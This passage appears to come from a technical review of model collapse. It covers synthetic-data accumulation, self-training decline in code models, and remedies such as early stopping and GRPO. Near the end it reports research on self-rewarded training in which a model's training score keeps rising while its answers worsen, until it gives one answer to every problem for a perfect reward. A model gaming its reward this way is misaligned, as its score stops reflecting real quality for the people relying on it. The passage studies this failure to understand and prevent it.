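Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, an error that grows without limit, vanishing variance and the loss of rare cases. In one study, the FID of an image generator doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse, but others took the same graph as evidence that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped growing.

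Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming results depend on the unrealistic assumption that all old data disappear after each generation. Developers keep their existing datasets, and new synthetic text joins real text on the internet. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore don't expect errors to grow catastrophically or without limit, but they expect models to lose some rare cases and think the benefit of adding data may change.

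Total collapse occurs when only one possible outcome is left. If each generation draws D items from a list of possible outcomes, the expected number of generations until total collapse is proportional to D times the entropy of the original distribution. With datasets as large as those of language models, trillions of generations could pass before anyone noticed it approaching.

But rare outcomes can vanish immediately, even when total collapse takes a long time. In the same model, an outcome expected to appear once in each dataset has a 37% chance of being absent from the next one. If it is absent, it can never return without other data.

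The accumulation results are more optimistic than *Strong Model Collapse* partly because they make different assumptions about the synthetic data. In the accumulation formula, collecting more samples per generation makes each generator more accurate, so the synthetic data improve too. *Strong Model Collapse* keeps the mismatch c² fixed while the dataset grows. The plateau should fall over time if better models produce better synthetic data, but more of the same data won't remove any errors that persist however good the generators become.

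Mixing real and synthetic data more carefully doesn't necessarily make the synthetic part useful. *Strong Model Collapse* also tests a scheme that trains a model on half real and half synthetic data, uses that model to produce better synthetic data, and repeats this five times. With this scheme, adding data reduced the error again, but training only on the real half gave better results.

Training in practice probably lies between replacement and unlimited accumulation. Vu and colleagues concluded from published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi models that developers reuse part of their old data, add new web data and train on a limited selection of the combined data. Newer reports give few details, so the evidence comes mostly from older models. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, test error seems to stabilise under this arrangement too, but as of early 2025 nobody had proved that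 it must.

The source of synthetic data may matter more than its share of the training data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that learn from each other. A model that trains only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if the model supplying that data is anchored in stable sources, but it collapses if errors can reach it from a model that isn't.

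### Language models trained on their own answers

Developers also deliberately train language models on the models' own answers, usually keeping or rewarding only the good ones. Checking the answers provides a signal from outside the model, even though the model wrote the text.

Such checks don't always prevent decline. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reports that four families of code-writing models all ended below their starting accuracy after five rounds of training on their own programs. Filtering the programs with outside checks or the model's own reviews changed how far accuracy fell, but no filter consistently preserved the original level. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from simulations with a linear model, in which filtering by an unbiased verifier kept the error below that of unfiltered retraining over 60 rounds.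 A possible reason for the difference is that removing wrong programs does not bring back correct but unusual ones that the model no longer writes.

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) studied Qwen-2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on programming problems. An outside program graded every answer as right or wrong, and training made the right answers more likely. In one long run, the share of problems that the larger model solved at the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The problems came from the same collection throughout, so a change of task did not cause the fall.

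Lin then trained both models in ten consecutive rounds of 20 steps and compared several remedies. Early stopping ends a round soon after the point where the previous round peaked and continues training from the best version of the model. The memory method records the effects of earlier rounds and selects what to keep. GRPO changes the training rule by grading each answer relative to other answers to the same problem. The table shows the share of problems solved at the end.

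| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Basic training | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| Memory of earlier rounds | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| Early stopping | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| GRPO | not listed | 20.7% |

The larger model ended with higher scores, but both sizes showed the same rise and fall. Larger models usually write better code to begin with, so the final scores don't show that size protects against decline. The averages also come from only three to five runs each and vary widely. At 7 billion parameters, scores fell about 17 percentage points from peak to end within a round under both GRPO and basic training. GRPO did better because it carried more of the gains into the next round.

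Lin suggests that training narrows the model to a few brittle patterns that had earned rewards. This narrowing may be a loss of directions, but the main evidence is a fall in accuracy, which could have other causes, such as training steps that are too large.

Early stopping works here because the outside grader detects the decline. Without a grader, the training score can keep rising as the answers get worse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) analyses models that answer each problem several times and are rewarded for answers that match their own majority answer. This training often helps at first, but eventually the model may give the same answer to every problem and receive a perfect reward.

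Ding's explanation involves a single direction that all problems share. Take problems with two possible answers, A and B, and three attempts at each problem. If the model chooses A with probability p, the average push towards A is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

At p = 0.6 the push is 0.048, and at p = 0.4 it is −0.048. If half the problems are at each probability, their pushes on any shared parameter cancel out. If chance then raises both probabilities by 0.02, the pushes become about 0.057 and −0.039. These no longer cancel, so the shared parameter moves further towards A and the imbalance grows. It keeps growing while the probabilities stay between about 0.21 and 0.79. Outside that range, the model's probabilities are extreme enough to counteract the shared push.

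More problems make collapse more likely. Each problem gets a smaller share of the training, so its own parameters take longer to make the model confident, while the shared parameter collects pushes from all of them. The critical number of problems is roughly

N = ln(1/δ) / ( λ² · ln(0.096/F) )

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance and λ measures how strongly the problems depend on the shared parameter. Starting from p = 0.6 with δ = 0.01, the threshold is about 660 problems if λ is 0.1 and about 165 if λ is 0.2. Ding cites earlier experiments in which training was stable with up to 128 problems and consistently failed with 512 or more.

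Tests on a small transformer support the mechanism. The collapse disappeared when Ding changed the output layer so that no parameter could push all the answers in the same direction, and it returned when he restored this shared direction. A bonus for keeping the two answers equally common was less effective because another shared direction then became unstable.

Of these language model failures, this one looks most like rank collapse, since answers to different problems end up moving together. But the shared direction is in parameter space, and the tests measure the answers and how an update on one problem affects the others, so they don't show that the effective rank of the features falls.

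The formula has no separate term for network size, but size could still matter through λ and the starting confidence. A larger network should tolerate more problems before collapsing if it shares fewer parameters between them, as Fu and colleagues' explanation of overfitting in small critics would suggest, but it should tolerate fewer if its extra parameters mostly strengthen a common bias.
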